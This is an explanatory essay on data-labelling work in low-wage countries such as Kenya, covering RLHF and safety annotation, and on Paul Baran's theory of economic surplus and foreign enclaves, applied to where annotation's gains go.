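# Data labelling in low-wage countries and Paul Baran's theory of economic surplus

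## Data labelling, AI safety training and Baran's question

Data labelling, or annotation, is paid work in which people sort, tag, rate, write or correct the data used to train and test AI systems. Much of it is done in low-wage countries, including Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela and Madagascar, while many of the buyers are American. When a worker in Nairobi labels harmful text for a developer in San Francisco, part of the gain reaches her as wages. The rest could go to the firm that employs her, the Kenyan state, the AI developer and its shareholders, or the people who use the chatbot. In 1957 the economist Paul Baran similarly asked who gained from foreign-owned plantations, mines and oil fields, and his answer contributed to what became dependency theory.

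Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) that from November 2021 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with its head office in San Francisco and labellers in Nairobi, Kenya. Around three dozen workers, in three teams, read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. By Perrigo's account, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work and the labellers earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, though the difference also had to cover offices, supervisors and benefits. These two rates leave out too much to answer Baran's question, including what the labels were for.

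### Three annotation tasks

Data labellers are also called annotators, raters, crowdworkers and microworkers, terms that *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats as largely interchangeable. These workers all make judgements about pieces of data, and a machine learning system then takes those judgements as correct.

Tagging images is the oldest and simplest kind of data labelling. A worker looks at a street photograph, outlines every pedestrian and picks the matching label. A model trained on enough of these examples can find pedestrians in unlabelled photographs, which a self-driving car needs to do. Some of the images are much grimmer. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told the news agency AFP that the work meant zooming in on crime-scene photographs to outline the wounds of the dead, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human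 work* (2025). *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50,000 people labelled 14 million pictures for ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision.

Chatbots brought a different task, choosing between answers. The worker types a request, perhaps for help with a letter, and the chatbot produces two replies. The worker clicks on the better one, then continues the conversation and chooses again.

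In the third task, the worker reads a passage and marks whether it is abusive and, if so, what kind of abuse it contains. Sama's labellers did this with passages of around 100 words to well over 1,000. The right label is often unclear. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a particular story counted as sexual violence, and the document that records her question contains no reply. She had to ask because the client sets the categories. Smart and colleagues argue that, across the industry, a small number of people at technology companies and leading institutions decide what counts as a correct label, and annotators seldom have a way to dispute it.

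### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices between answers into a score that a chatbot can learn to increase. The standard early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers that the company trained its language model to imitate. They then ranked competing answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. In the usual design, the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. In the last step, the chatbot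 writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the labellers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A modest amount of labour had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, and AI models supply part of the feedback, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

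Safety annotation is the part of this work that aims to make a model refuse, detect or avoid harmful output, though the clicks can be the same as in other labelling. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the developer Anthropic gave crowdworkers one of two instructions. Some asked the chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke it into harmful replies, such as plans for a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one so that training could steer the model away from it. Reward models that had learned mainly from one set of choices did much worse than chance on the other. Labels for helpfulness are therefore a poor substitute for labels for harm, and a developer that wants a harmless chatbot has to obtain labels for harm as well.

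Safety annotation can also be used outside RLHF. OpenAI used the labelled passages from Nairobi to train a separate model to detect abusive text, which it built into ChatGPT to catch such text before users saw it. The same labels helped to clean the data for later models. InstructGPT is nearly the reverse case, since it relied on human feedback throughout but, as Bai and colleagues point out, included no harmlessness training.

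### The supply chain, link by link

The chain starts with the AI developer, which decides what data it wants and writes the instructions. Lambert, who has bought such data himself, describes a typical purchase of preference data. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on detailed guidelines that cover many corner cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches over, for example, six weeks. The developer checks each batch, corrects the guidelines as it goes, and discards much of the early data.

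The vendor, the company that sells the annotation, comes next and may pass the work on. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, reaches workers through its subsidiaries Remotasks and Outlier. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that other contracts run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. Tubaro and colleagues describe a chain that led to a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had interpreted its users' speech correctly. The client, a US technology company, used a Chinese platform, which had posted the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor, while an Italian contractor managed the work from day to day.

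The annotator at the end of the chain has no contract with the developer but may still work inside its systems. A Kenyan worker whom Arends calls Grace trained Meta's AI for Sama in Nairobi, on a shift from ten at night to six in the morning. Sama's software logged her attendance, but everything else ran on Meta's own tools, which recorded her output and even her bathroom breaks. Meta was legally Sama's customer, though during her shift it looked much like her manager.

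Vendors are either outsourcing firms or platforms, and the type affects what a host country, the country where the annotators live and work, can keep. Outsourcing firms such as Sama resemble call centres, with premises, human supervisors and employees who are often on short contracts. Platforms such as Clickworker distribute tasks online to independent contractors, manage them mostly through software and pay them by the task, often only once the client has approved the result. The 40 InstructGPT labellers came through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Madagascar mostly has firms, with offices in the capital and French clients. In Venezuela people mostly work from home for international platforms. Egypt has both. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) looks at people who find tasks on global platforms, and small Egyptian firms serve clients in China and the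 Gulf. A firm with an office in Antananarivo pays local rent and local managers, whereas a platform can operate in Caracas with nothing there except the workers.

Tubaro and colleagues treat platforms and outsourcing firms as ends of a continuum. This seems right, because Appen, a long-established company, appears as a platform in *Data Work in Egypt* and as an outsourcing firm in the best map of the industry so far.

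That map was published in March 2026 by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors. Of these, 20 have their head offices in the United States, and nearly all the rest are in other rich countries. Amazon appears to use 18 vendors, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The true numbers may be higher, because Silva had only public material to work from, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to name their annotation suppliers. The map also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic as buyers, which limits its use for studying safety annotation. A head office in California is only weak evidence of where a vendor's profits go, and it doesn't show how large they are or whether there are any.

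In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) worked with a union of African content moderators and traced 17 large firms across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The clients were mostly North American and European. The amount of money passing along these chains is very uncertain. One market research firm estimates the industry's size for 2024 at $1.2 billion, and another at $3.8 billion.

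### Paul Baran and the puzzle of the poor countries

Baran was born in 1909 in Mykolaiv, in what is now Ukraine. He received his doctorate in Berlin in April 1933, fled Germany the following month and reached the United States in 1939. During the war he worked on price controls and then for American intelligence. After three years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, he joined Stanford in 1949, where he was for many years the only tenured Marxist economist in the country. His book *The Political Economy of Growth* (1957) asked why poor countries had not industrialised and grown rich after generations of trade with rich ones, a question that decolonisation had made urgent. The leading American answer was modernization theory. According to Stephens (2016) in *The Accidental Marxist*, the theory placed societies on a single line from traditional to modern and assumed that each moved along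 it more or less on its own. On this view, a poor country was further back and needed capital, skills or a more enterprising culture to catch up.

Dependency theory took from Baran the idea that rich and poor countries belong to one economic system, and that a country's place in that system can help to keep it poor. John Bellamy Foster, writing in Monthly Review in 2007, traced the modern form of this idea to the 1950s and above all to Baran's book. According to Stephens, the version that first reached American readers came from Andre Gunder Frank, whose central ideas grew out of arguments among Latin American historians, while Baran's friend and co-author Paul Sweezy published Frank's book and influenced how readers classified it. Baran was therefore one source among several. Dissent's *Towards Dynamic Barbarism* dismissed Baran's book at the time as "a crude propagandist's brief" for the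 Soviet path. Baran held that rapid development was impossible without comprehensive planning, and later reaffirmed this in a passage that Zigedy (2025) quotes in *Revisiting Paul Baran's 'The Political Economy of Growth' for today*. Readers can reject that view and still find his analysis of why countries stay poor useful, and only that analysis bears on annotation.

### Three claims that need separating

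Critics of the annotation industry often treat three claims as one, though each can be true without the others. The claims are that annotators are badly paid, that surplus (roughly what an economy produces beyond what it consumes) leaves the host country, and that the host country is dependent, meaning that decisions and growth elsewhere shape its development.

Bad pay can occur without any transfer abroad. The data workers Tubaro and colleagues surveyed in France used a French platform with mostly French clients, and few could live on what it paid. Profit can also go abroad when the pay is good. Outlier has advertised work for experts, including experts in Malay, at $30 to $50 an hour. A linguist in Malaysia would be well paid at that rate, but any profit on her work would go to an American company.

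Dependence is harder to establish. Annotators at firms in Madagascar earn about as much as others in the local outsourcing trade, and many of their employers are local companies. But the firms depend on foreign clients, whose orders rise and fall, so annotators' contracts are short. This does not yet make Madagascar dependent in Baran's sense, since its exports of computing services of every kind came to only $73 million in 2018. Payslips can show whether annotators are badly paid, but finding out whether surplus leaves the country requires the accounts of vendors and developers, most of which are private. A claim about dependence requires evidence about the whole economy.

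## What Baran meant by economic surplus

A country can build new factories, roads and schools only from output it doesn't consume. Baran called this output the economic surplus. He defined three versions of it in the second chapter of *The Political Economy of Growth*, published in Brazil as *A Economia Política do Desenvolvimento* (1984).

Actual surplus is a society's actual output minus its actual consumption, which is the same as its saving. It takes the form of new buildings and equipment, larger stocks of goods, foreign currency and hoarded gold. Consumption includes what the rich and the state use up, so the actual surplus excludes the cost of mansions and armies. Whether a purchase counts as consumption depends on its use, so a car is consumption if a family drives it and investment if it joins a taxi fleet.

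Potential surplus is potential output minus essential consumption. Potential output is what a society could produce with the technology, natural resources and workers it already has. Essential consumption is what its people need, including the necessary costs of government.

**Planned surplus** is the difference between optimum output and optimum consumption, both of which a socialist society chooses through a plan. The society might choose less than the maximum output to shorten the working day or abandon dangerous work such as coal mining, and it would normally let people consume more than the essentials. The planned surplus could be zero. Baran applied this concept only to comprehensive socialist planning, so it has little bearing on commercial labelling contracts.

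Subtracting actual from potential surplus shows where the two can differ:

potential surplus − actual surplus = (potential output − actual output) + (actual consumption − essential consumption)

A country can thus fall short of its potential by producing too little or by consuming too much of the wrong things.

### Where Baran looked for potential surplus

The first of Baran's four sources of potential surplus is excess consumption, mainly by people with high incomes, though in the United States he included the middle classes. Surplus is a yearly flow, whereas a fortune is a stock built up over years, and much of it may already consist of factories. Zigedy cites an Oxfam report that Africa's four richest billionaires own $57.4 billion, more than about half of the continent's 1.5 billion people combined, as evidence of plentiful potential surplus. But only the billionaires' yearly spending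 on luxuries belongs under excess consumption.

Baran's next category is unproductive labour, meaning work that people pay for only because of conditions peculiar to capitalism and that a rationally organised society wouldn't want. His examples include soldiers, arms makers, advertising agents, speculators, clergy and lawyers who specialise in tax avoidance. He didn't intend the term as an insult, and thought most of these people worked hard for their pay. Doctors, teachers, scientists and artists also live off the surplus in his account, but a rational society would want many more of them, so he didn't treat their upkeep as money available for development.

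These two categories overlap because Baran also listed the makers of luxuries as unproductive workers. A yacht is excess consumption and the person who builds it is unproductive labour, so anyone adding up the potential surplus has to take care to count the yacht only once. Lippit (1985), in *The Concept of the Surplus in Economic Development*, found Baran's insights valuable but thought that confusion and inconsistencies in his presentation had helped keep others from following them up.

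Wasteful organisation covers idle factories, needless varieties of the same product, firms too small to be efficient, and monopolies with little reason to cut costs. Baran used a study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, which found that American industry ran at 80 to 83% of capacity between 1925 and 1929 and could have produced about 19% more, worth some $15 billion. He also quoted an account of the chemical company Du Pont, which had a pigment that suited both paint and cloth. The director of one of its laboratories wanted more research into additives that would make the pigment useless for cloth.

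The last category is unemployment, which Baran blamed mainly on a lack of demand. In 1938 the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Isador Lubin, told a federal inquiry that the country had lost about 43 million worker-years of employment since 1929. He put the lost income at $133 billion, compared with a national income of $81 billion in 1929. Baran's best evidence that much of the potential surplus had been real came from the war. The United States put 12 million people into the war effort, armed itself and supplied its allies, and civilian consumption still rose.

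### One country in numbers

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, after replacing worn-out equipment. Its people and government consume 90, of which 60 are essential, 20 are luxuries and 10 go to an army the country doesn't need. In the table, Baran's four kinds of loss are removed one at a time. At each step, the people who made luxuries or served in the army switch to building machines and roads.

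| | Output | Consumption | Surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The country as it is | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The rich give up luxuries | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Soldiers build roads instead | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Half-empty factories merge | 108 | 60 | 48 |
| The unemployed find work | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The actual surplus is 10 units and the potential surplus is 60. Of the 50-unit difference, 30 units come from using existing output differently and 20 from producing more. This is why Baran thought that realising the potential surplus would take a drastic change in the structure of society.

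Now suppose a foreign company owns the country's mine and sends its profit of 6 units home. This means that 6 units of exports leave the country and no imports come back in exchange. The country still produces 10 units more than it consumes, but it has only 4 left to invest. If every 4 units of investment add 1 unit to yearly output, output grows by 1% the following year instead of 2.5%.

The example also shows a limit of the definition. Baran treated actual surplus and saving as identical, but here the country has a surplus of 10 and its residents save only 4. According to Tamás Szmrecsányi, who wrote the introduction to the Brazilian edition, Baran had noted in a 1953 article that his account, strictly speaking, described an economy without foreign transactions. For an exporting industry such as annotation, it's clearer to measure the surplus where people produce it and then ask how much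 of it leaves the country.

### Profit, value added, surplus value and rent

A hypothetical labelling firm shows how surplus differs from familiar quantities such as revenue and profit. The firm sells $100 of labels and spends $20 on electricity and software. It pays $50 in wages and $10 in tax, which leaves the owner with $20. The workers and the state spend everything they receive, while the owner, who lives locally, spends $15 and saves $5. The firm therefore contributes $5, the amount saved, to the country's actual surplus.

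The firm's value added is $80, which is its sales minus the inputs it bought from other firms. The sum of value added across all firms is the country's output. Baran subtracted consumption from this total to get the surplus, so a country can have high value added and no surplus if it consumes everything it produces.

The accounting profit is $20. The owner consumes three quarters of it, so that part never becomes actual surplus. If the workers had saved $5 of their wages, actual surplus would have risen without any change in profit. Profit also belongs to a single firm, and one firm can gain it at another's expense. If a client negotiates the price of the labels down by $5, its profit rises and the labelling firm's falls by the same amount, so their combined profit does not change.

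Marx's surplus value, roughly $30 here, is the net product minus the workers' real income. It includes the tax and the whole profit, regardless of who spends them. Baran pointed out that his actual surplus is smaller because it leaves out what capitalists and the state consume. Compared with surplus value, his potential surplus leaves out the essential needs of capitalists and the state but includes output that nobody yet produces.

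Some later writers have moved back towards Marx. *Paul Baran's economic surplus concept, the Baran Ratio* (2020) describes the surplus as the output and income that exceed what most people consume and go mostly to the highest class. That definition includes the owner's $15 of spending, which Baran's actual surplus excludes. A figure for "the surplus" can therefore mean different things in different works.

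Marx measured value in labour time, whereas Baran and Sweezy's later book, *Monopoly Capital*, used market prices. Mattick (1966) examined the book from the standpoint of Marx's original theory. Using prices is an advantage when studying labelling contracts, because someone who rejects the labour theory of value can still measure an actual surplus in dollars.

Rent, or producer surplus, is what a seller receives above the least they would have accepted. If the firm's workers would have done the job for $40, $10 of their $50 is rent. They may be much better off, but they spend the money, so it adds nothing to Baran's actual surplus. Thomas Lambert, in *The Economic Surplus, the Baran Ratio, and Long Wave Cycles*, distinguishes this "Marshallian" surplus, a concept from microeconomics, from the surplus of a whole economy.

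If the owner instead lives in California, all $20 of profit leaves the host country. Nobody in the host country consumes any of it, so the full $20 counts as surplus that the country produced and transferred abroad, whether she saves it or spends it on a holiday.

### Three hard cases

Labelling work can send surplus abroad and still leave a country with more to invest. Suppose a jobless graduate, whose family spends $4 a day on her, starts labelling for a foreign vendor. She produces $10 of value added a day, earns $7 and spends $6, and the vendor keeps $3. If her family saves the $4 it used to spend on her, the country's output rises by $10 a day and its consumption by $2, so its actual surplus rises by $8. Of this, $3 goes abroad and $5 stays, made up of the $1 she saves and the $4 her family saves.

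Judging the same job by potential surplus is harder. If a rational society would want the labels, her job turns part of the potential surplus into actual surplus. If the labels serve only to target advertising, Baran would presumably have said that she had gone from unemployment to unproductive labour, and the waste would remain. She might also have produced more as an engineer. Baran was unsure how much weight to give unemployment in poor countries. Szmrecsányi reports that the 1953 article left out unemployment caused by weak demand, partly because Baran thought it mattered little there. The 1957 book includes it.

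An annotator on a platform might spend eight hours at her computer and be paid for five. Her three hours of waiting produce nothing that anyone buys, so they add nothing to the actual surplus. They can count towards potential surplus as idle capacity. How much they count depends on what else she could have done with the time. If she looks after her children or studies for an exam while she waits, the loss is smaller than three hours.

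Some of the waiting may also be useful to the client. Fire brigades pay firefighters to wait because their readiness is valuable, and a client that can get labels within minutes benefits in the same way from labellers who wait unpaid. In that case, the price of the labels understates what the host country supplies, as does any surplus figure based on that price. Correcting the figure would require an estimate of what the readiness is worth, which payslips don't contain.

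Suppose an AI developer receives $10 billion from customers and spends $15 billion on chips, computing, staff and data, so it reports a loss of $5 billion. Its suppliers may still be making large profits from its payments, so others may be capturing a surplus even though the developer is losing money. The loss also depends on how accountants treat the model. If $8 billion of the spending went on training a model that will earn money for several years, the model resembles the taxi by Baran's test of use, and the $8 billion is investment. Excluding that investment, the developer took in $3 billion more than it spent. But if a competitor makes the model worthless within months, the $8 billion has bought very little, and the $5 billion loss is the better description.

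### Who decides what is essential?

The main objection to potential surplus is that it depends on the values of whoever measures it. In the invented country, an analyst who thinks people need 75 units instead of 60 gets a potential surplus of 45, although nothing in the country has changed. Reasonable people could disagree by that much over whether weddings, private tutors, smartphones and churches are needs.

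Unproductive labour is even harder to define. *The Marxist entanglement II* traces the idea to an eighteenth-century quarrel between the nobility and the bourgeoisie over who contributed more to society. The French economist François Quesnay thought that only those who tilled the land were productive, while Adam Smith favoured the industrial entrepreneur and Marx the industrial working class. In a passage that Baran quotes, Smith classed doctors, clergy and musicians as unproductive. Baran kept the clergy in that group but removed doctors. Szmrecsányi, though generally an admirer, calls the definition vague, unconvincing, dogmatic and contradictory, and thinks Baran's exceptions for doctors and teachers show this.

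Marx's distinction between productive and unproductive labour can't be used to defend Baran's, because the two use different tests. As Gough explains in *Marx's Theory of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, Marx considered labour productive if it creates surplus value, and Baran reinterpreted the idea. A labeller who earns a profit for her employer is productive in Marx's sense whatever the labels are for, but in Baran's sense it depends on whether a rational society would want them.

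One of Baran's replies was that the usual alternative is no more neutral. Economists tend to judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which the economy itself has helped to form. He imagined a society of cannibals that distributes its victims efficiently, according to what everyone wants and can afford. An economist could confirm that the cannibals were following their own rules, but could conclude nothing from this about human welfare.

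This is a good argument against treating market demand as the final test of welfare, but it doesn't show that Baran's own test is any better. Glick, Lozada and Bush similarly find serious moral problems in consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain, and in a test that approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. They consider that test unfair to the poor. Mainstream economists therefore face a version of the same objection, but that doesn't answer it.

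Baran's practical reply is stronger. Where people are poor and buy few kinds of goods, he argued, investigators can measure essential consumption in calories, clothing, fuel and living space. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics and a committee at the University of California already used similar concepts to study the cost of living. Wartime governments had evidently found a way to decide what was essential, since they rationed goods, gave productive workers better ration cards and moved people out of inessential jobs.

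But a government at war has one overriding aim, so it can ask what people need to achieve it. In peacetime people disagree about the aim itself. Baran thought "objective reason", informed by science and changing with history, should decide. This names a standard but gives people who disagree no way to settle the matter. They can mostly agree on how many calories a person needs, but not on whether society needs churches or advertising.

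Later writers have tried to make the judgement more consistent or more democratic. Shaikh and Tonak (1994) reclassified military, bureaucratic and financial activities in the US national accounts as social consumption, because they use up wealth instead of creating it. People can dispute this rule, but those who apply it to the same accounts should get about the same answer. Santarcángelo and Borroni credit this work and later studies with making a definition of surplus in Marx's terms usable today. *Surplus and freedom* instead makes democratic deliberation over the surplus central to its idea of communism. This approach accepts that the judgement involves values and lets the public choose them, but an analyst has no figure to use until the public has deliberated.

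Most of the important questions about labelling contracts can be answered using only actual surplus. Researchers can use payment records to find out who receives the price of an hour's labelling and how much leaves the host country as profit, interest or fees. To find out how much of the remainder the country saves, they need figures for actual consumption, which Baran noted most statistical offices already collect. They can even judge whether graduates would produce more elsewhere by comparing labelling with jobs that exist. They still have to make some choices, such as whether to count a trained model as an investment, and they need a benchmark price to claim that the labels are underpriced. But the dispute over essential consumption matters mainly for Baran's charge that local elites waste much of what stays in the country.

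## Baran's argument about plantations, mines and foreign enclaves

A poor country can have a large potential surplus and still invest very little. In chapters six and seven of *The Political Economy of Growth*, Baran argued that landowners, merchants, monopolists, foreign companies and governments took the surplus in such countries, and that few of them had much reason to build new industry with it. He concluded that a shortage of capital was not the main obstacle to development.

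Part of Baran's evidence came from unpublished estimates by Harry Oshima, which compared what five Asian countries could have invested with what they did invest.

| Country | Potential surplus, % of output | Gross investment, % of output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malaya, 1947 | 33 | 10 |
| Thailand | 32 | 6 |
| Ceylon, 1951 | 30 | 10 |
| Philippines, 1948 | 25 | 9 |
| India | 15 | 5 |

Potential surplus has a narrower meaning here than in Baran's original definition, because it leaves out anything idle workers and factories might add. The estimates are also rough, and elsewhere in the same chapter Baran put India's potential surplus at 25% of national income or more. But even on Oshima's lower figure, India was investing only a third of what it could.

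### Who takes the surplus

Baran thought that at least half of what agriculture produced in poor countries was probably surplus. Peasants gave it up as rent, tax and interest, which often took more than half of a family's small net income. The landowners who received the rent spent much of it on grand houses, servants and travel. Baran blamed this partly on aristocratic custom, but he also thought landowners had sound economic reasons not to invest in their farms. Machinery was expensive and labour was cheap, crop prices swung widely, and high interest rates discouraged improvements that took years to pay off. A landlord who irrigated his tenants' fields could hardly recover the cost from people living close to subsistence. Owners with money to spare therefore lent it out or bought more land.

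Outside agriculture, Baran counted four groups that claimed a share of the surplus, starting with merchants and moneylenders. A peasant short of cash after a bad harvest borrowed from a trader against the next crop, sold him that crop at the trader's price, and bought tools and cloth from him too. Most traders competed fiercely and earned little, but there were so many that their combined income was large. The richest could have built factories, but they usually did better from land, lending and foreign trade. Baran therefore argued that poor countries, like every society, had enterprising people, but that much of their talent was wasted in trade.

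Merchants in Western Europe and Japan had also been slow to put their money into industry, though in the end they did. Baran attributed the difference to foreign competition. Colonial rule and unequal treaties kept poor countries' markets open to Western manufactures when new local factories most needed protection. This did lasting damage because one investment creates customers for the next. A cotton mill needs repairs and its workers need shoes, so where nobody builds the mill, the repair shop and the shoe factory have fewer customers.

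When a modern factory did open, often with foreign partners, it tended to be large enough to supply the whole market. Its owners bought the machinery abroad and then secured tariffs and government favours to keep competitors out. These industrial monopolists, Baran's next claimants on the surplus, had little reason to expand and made it very hard for anyone else to enter. Like the landowners' rents, their profits went into mansions, land, speculation and accounts abroad.

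The remaining claimants were foreign companies and the state. Baran thought foreign firms that sold to the local market were much like local monopolists, except that they sent more of their profit abroad. He focused mostly on the companies that produced for export, which held nearly all the foreign capital in poor countries. He looked in turn at their original investment, their daily operations and their influence on the country as a whole.

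### The original investment

Baran argued that foreign export companies brought in much less capital than people assumed. Outside the oil industry, most had started with little capital, because their main asset was land seized from its inhabitants or bought from a local ruler for a token price. They then financed their growth out of profits. Baran cited Arthur Salter's figures for Britain, whose foreign investments rose from about £1 billion in 1870 to nearly £4 billion in 1913. New investment over that period came to only about 40% of the income from earlier investments, so British investors as a group took out far more than they put in.

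Salter's totals cover rich and poor countries together, so they can't show what happened in any one colony. Baran's American figures are also less lopsided. In 1954 private American investment abroad was about $3 billion, and income from earlier investments was about $2.8 billion.

Much of the money never reached the host country. A company that opened a mine bought its drills and locomotives at home, which enlarged the market for British or American manufacturers. Its local spending went on roads, offices and workers' housing, and even these relied on imported materials and foreign engineers.

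### Day-to-day operations

Once a mine is running, what the host country gets from it depends first on the local share, which is the part of the mine's gross receipts that goes to people, firms and the state in that country. Baran collected the figures he could find on this share.

| Industry | People employed | Paid locally |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan oil | 2% of the labour force | at most 20% of export value, excluding payments to the government |
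| Chilean mining, chiefly copper | about 8% of workers before the First World War, fewer later | about 20% of output value |
| Bolivian tin | about 5% of workers | wages of about 25% of receipts in the late 1940s |
| Middle Eastern oil | at most 0.34% of the population | wages of under 5% of receipts |

These percentages measure slightly different things. The Venezuelan figure includes local purchases, but wages made up about seven eighths of it, or roughly 17.5% of export value. Baran was certain the Bolivian figure was too high, because it converted wages into dollars at the official exchange rate. Across good and bad years, he put the usual wage share at around 15%, with extremes of 5% and 25%.

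The share of receipts that goes to wages depends heavily on world prices. Suppose a mine receives $100 million a year and pays $15 million in wages. If the price of its ore rises by half, receipts rise to $150 million. The mine still produces about as much ore with the same workers, so wages stay at $15 million and their share falls from 15% to 10%. Baran concluded that higher export prices mostly raised profits, and that whether they helped the host country depended on who received those profits.

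Some of the wages left the country too. Foreign managers were well paid, saved a lot to take home and bought imported goods. Local workers mostly spent everything they earned, but on food, simple craft goods and imports. For many years, Bolivia's mining companies ran stores stocked mainly from abroad. None of this gave investors much reason to build factories in Bolivia.

These figures all come from mines and oil fields, which need expensive machinery and relatively few workers. Baran offered no comparable figure for plantations, though they are central to his argument. Beckford's *Toward an Appropriate Theoretical Framework for Agricultural Development Planning and Policy* lists a large hired workforce among the defining features of Caribbean plantations, so wages probably took a larger share of their receipts. The 15% average is an even worse guide to data labelling, because vendors mostly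 sell people's time.

The Venezuelan figure also leaves out the state's share. Suppose oil exports bring in $100 million, of which $20 million goes on local wages and supplies and $20 million on costs abroad. From 1943 the companies had to split their profits equally with the Venezuelan government, so the state would receive $30 million of the remaining $60 million, bringing the local share to 50%. For a country with a strong bargaining position, then, Baran's case has to rest on what the government does with the money that stays, rather than on how little stays.

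The transferred surplus is the part of the surplus that leaves the country as profit, interest, fees or underpriced exports. Many companies could underprice exports because they owned the refinery, and sometimes the ships, as well as the mine. By selling cheaply to its own refinery, a company could report a small profit in the country where it owed royalties and a large one elsewhere. Baran accepted that the flows varied and that in some years companies invested more in a country than they took out. In 1949 payments to foreign investors absorbed 5% of India's foreign currency earnings, 17.1% of Chile's, 34.3% of Northern Rhodesia's and 53.1% of Iran's. Baran thought that comparing such payments with national income understated the damage, because only the surplus is available for investment. If a country's surplus is 15% of national income and 3% of national income goes abroad, the country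 loses a fifth of what it could have invested.

He also argued that the profits were unusually high. Between 1947 and 1951, Belgian companies in the Congo earned 16.2% a year on their capital and reserves, compared with 7.2% for companies operating in Belgium. Baran didn't ask how much of this gap was a reward for extra risk. His British evidence is weaker. J. F. Rippy had surveyed more than 120 companies in poor countries, and all but 10 had averaged over 10% a year on the face value of their ordinary shares for at least a decade. But Rippy's title describes the companies as samples of *profitable* investments, so the survey shows little about what a typical investor earned.

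### Influence on the country as a whole

Baran thought the worst effect of foreign companies was political. Local merchants grew rich by supplying these companies or by reselling peasants' crops. Local monopolists did not have to compete with companies that exported everything they produced, and landowners gained from higher land prices and well-paid posts for their relatives. All three groups stood to lose from industrialisation, which would bring new competitors and a stronger working class, so they used their influence to keep things as they were.

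The foreign companies, too, stood to lose from development, because it would make labour scarcer and unions stronger. A government serious about industry would also raise taxes and royalties, restrict the export of profits, put tariffs on imported equipment and perhaps nationalise the mines. Baran therefore argued that the fundamental aim of imperialism in his day was to prevent the development of poor countries or, failing that, to slow and control it.

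Baran's most detailed example is Venezuela. In 1948 army officers overthrew the elected president, Rómulo Gallegos, whose party had won the state a larger share of oil income and begun to spend some of it on development. Days later Gallegos said that the American oil companies and local reactionaries had encouraged the coup, and Baran believed him. The companies had a motive, since popular pressure for nationalisation was growing, but the accusation of a president who had just been overthrown is weak evidence that they acted on it.

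The political argument also explains why Baran wrote that it was hard to say which did more harm, foreign companies taking their profits out of a country or reinvesting them there. Reinvestment enlarged the mine and strengthened everyone who depended on it. The theory is difficult to test because it predicts harm whatever the companies do with their profits. The best test is a comparison with countries that kept foreign capital out. Baran's main example was Japan, which had industrialised, but it's impossible to tell from one country how much of its success came from escaping foreign investment.

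### Four defences of foreign enterprise

Baran listed four claims that defenders of foreign companies made:

- The profits they send home cost the host country nothing, because without the investment those profits wouldn't exist.
- Their wages and local purchases raise people's incomes.
- They lead to the building of roads, railways and power stations, and they pass on modern skills.
- Their taxes and royalties give governments the means to pay for development.

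He rejected the claim about costless profits mainly because a country might later have developed its resources itself, on better terms.

Baran conceded that even a small rise in the wage share mattered a great deal to extremely poor people, but he objected that too few people benefited to change the economy. *The Economist* had praised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company for housing 16,000 Iranian families, a record in the industry, but Iran had 18 million people. Baran also doubted the companies' motives. He described their spending on workers' welfare as a "full-belly policy", a phrase from the nutrition writer Josué de Castro, because it fed people so that they would work harder. One of his examples was an American report that praised malaria control on Brazil's Vitória-Minas railway because it had allowed the line to cut its maintenance crews by a third. Motives matter less here than Baran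 implied, since a worker who no longer has malaria is better off whatever the company's reasons. The loss of a third of the maintenance jobs is better evidence for his case.

Baran argued that infrastructure can make an investment cheaper without giving anyone a reason to make it. A power station built for a mine can lower the cost of running a factory nearby, but nobody will build the factory unless there are customers for its goods. He thought industrial growth leads to railways, whereas defenders of the enclaves had it the other way round. The enclaves' railways also ran from the mines to the ports. Where trade rather than industry dominated the economy, new facilities only made trade easier. British banks in India and Egypt, for example, financed merchants and competed with the local moneylenders instead of lending to industry.

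Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, had made a similar point in 1950. He argued that some foreign investment was located in a poor country but remained economically part of the investing country. Such an investment is a **foreign enclave**, a foreign-controlled export business with few economic ties to its surroundings. Beckford found a physical example in the Caribbean, where sugar plantations had roads, electricity and running water but the surrounding districts did not, even when the plantations had capacity to spare.

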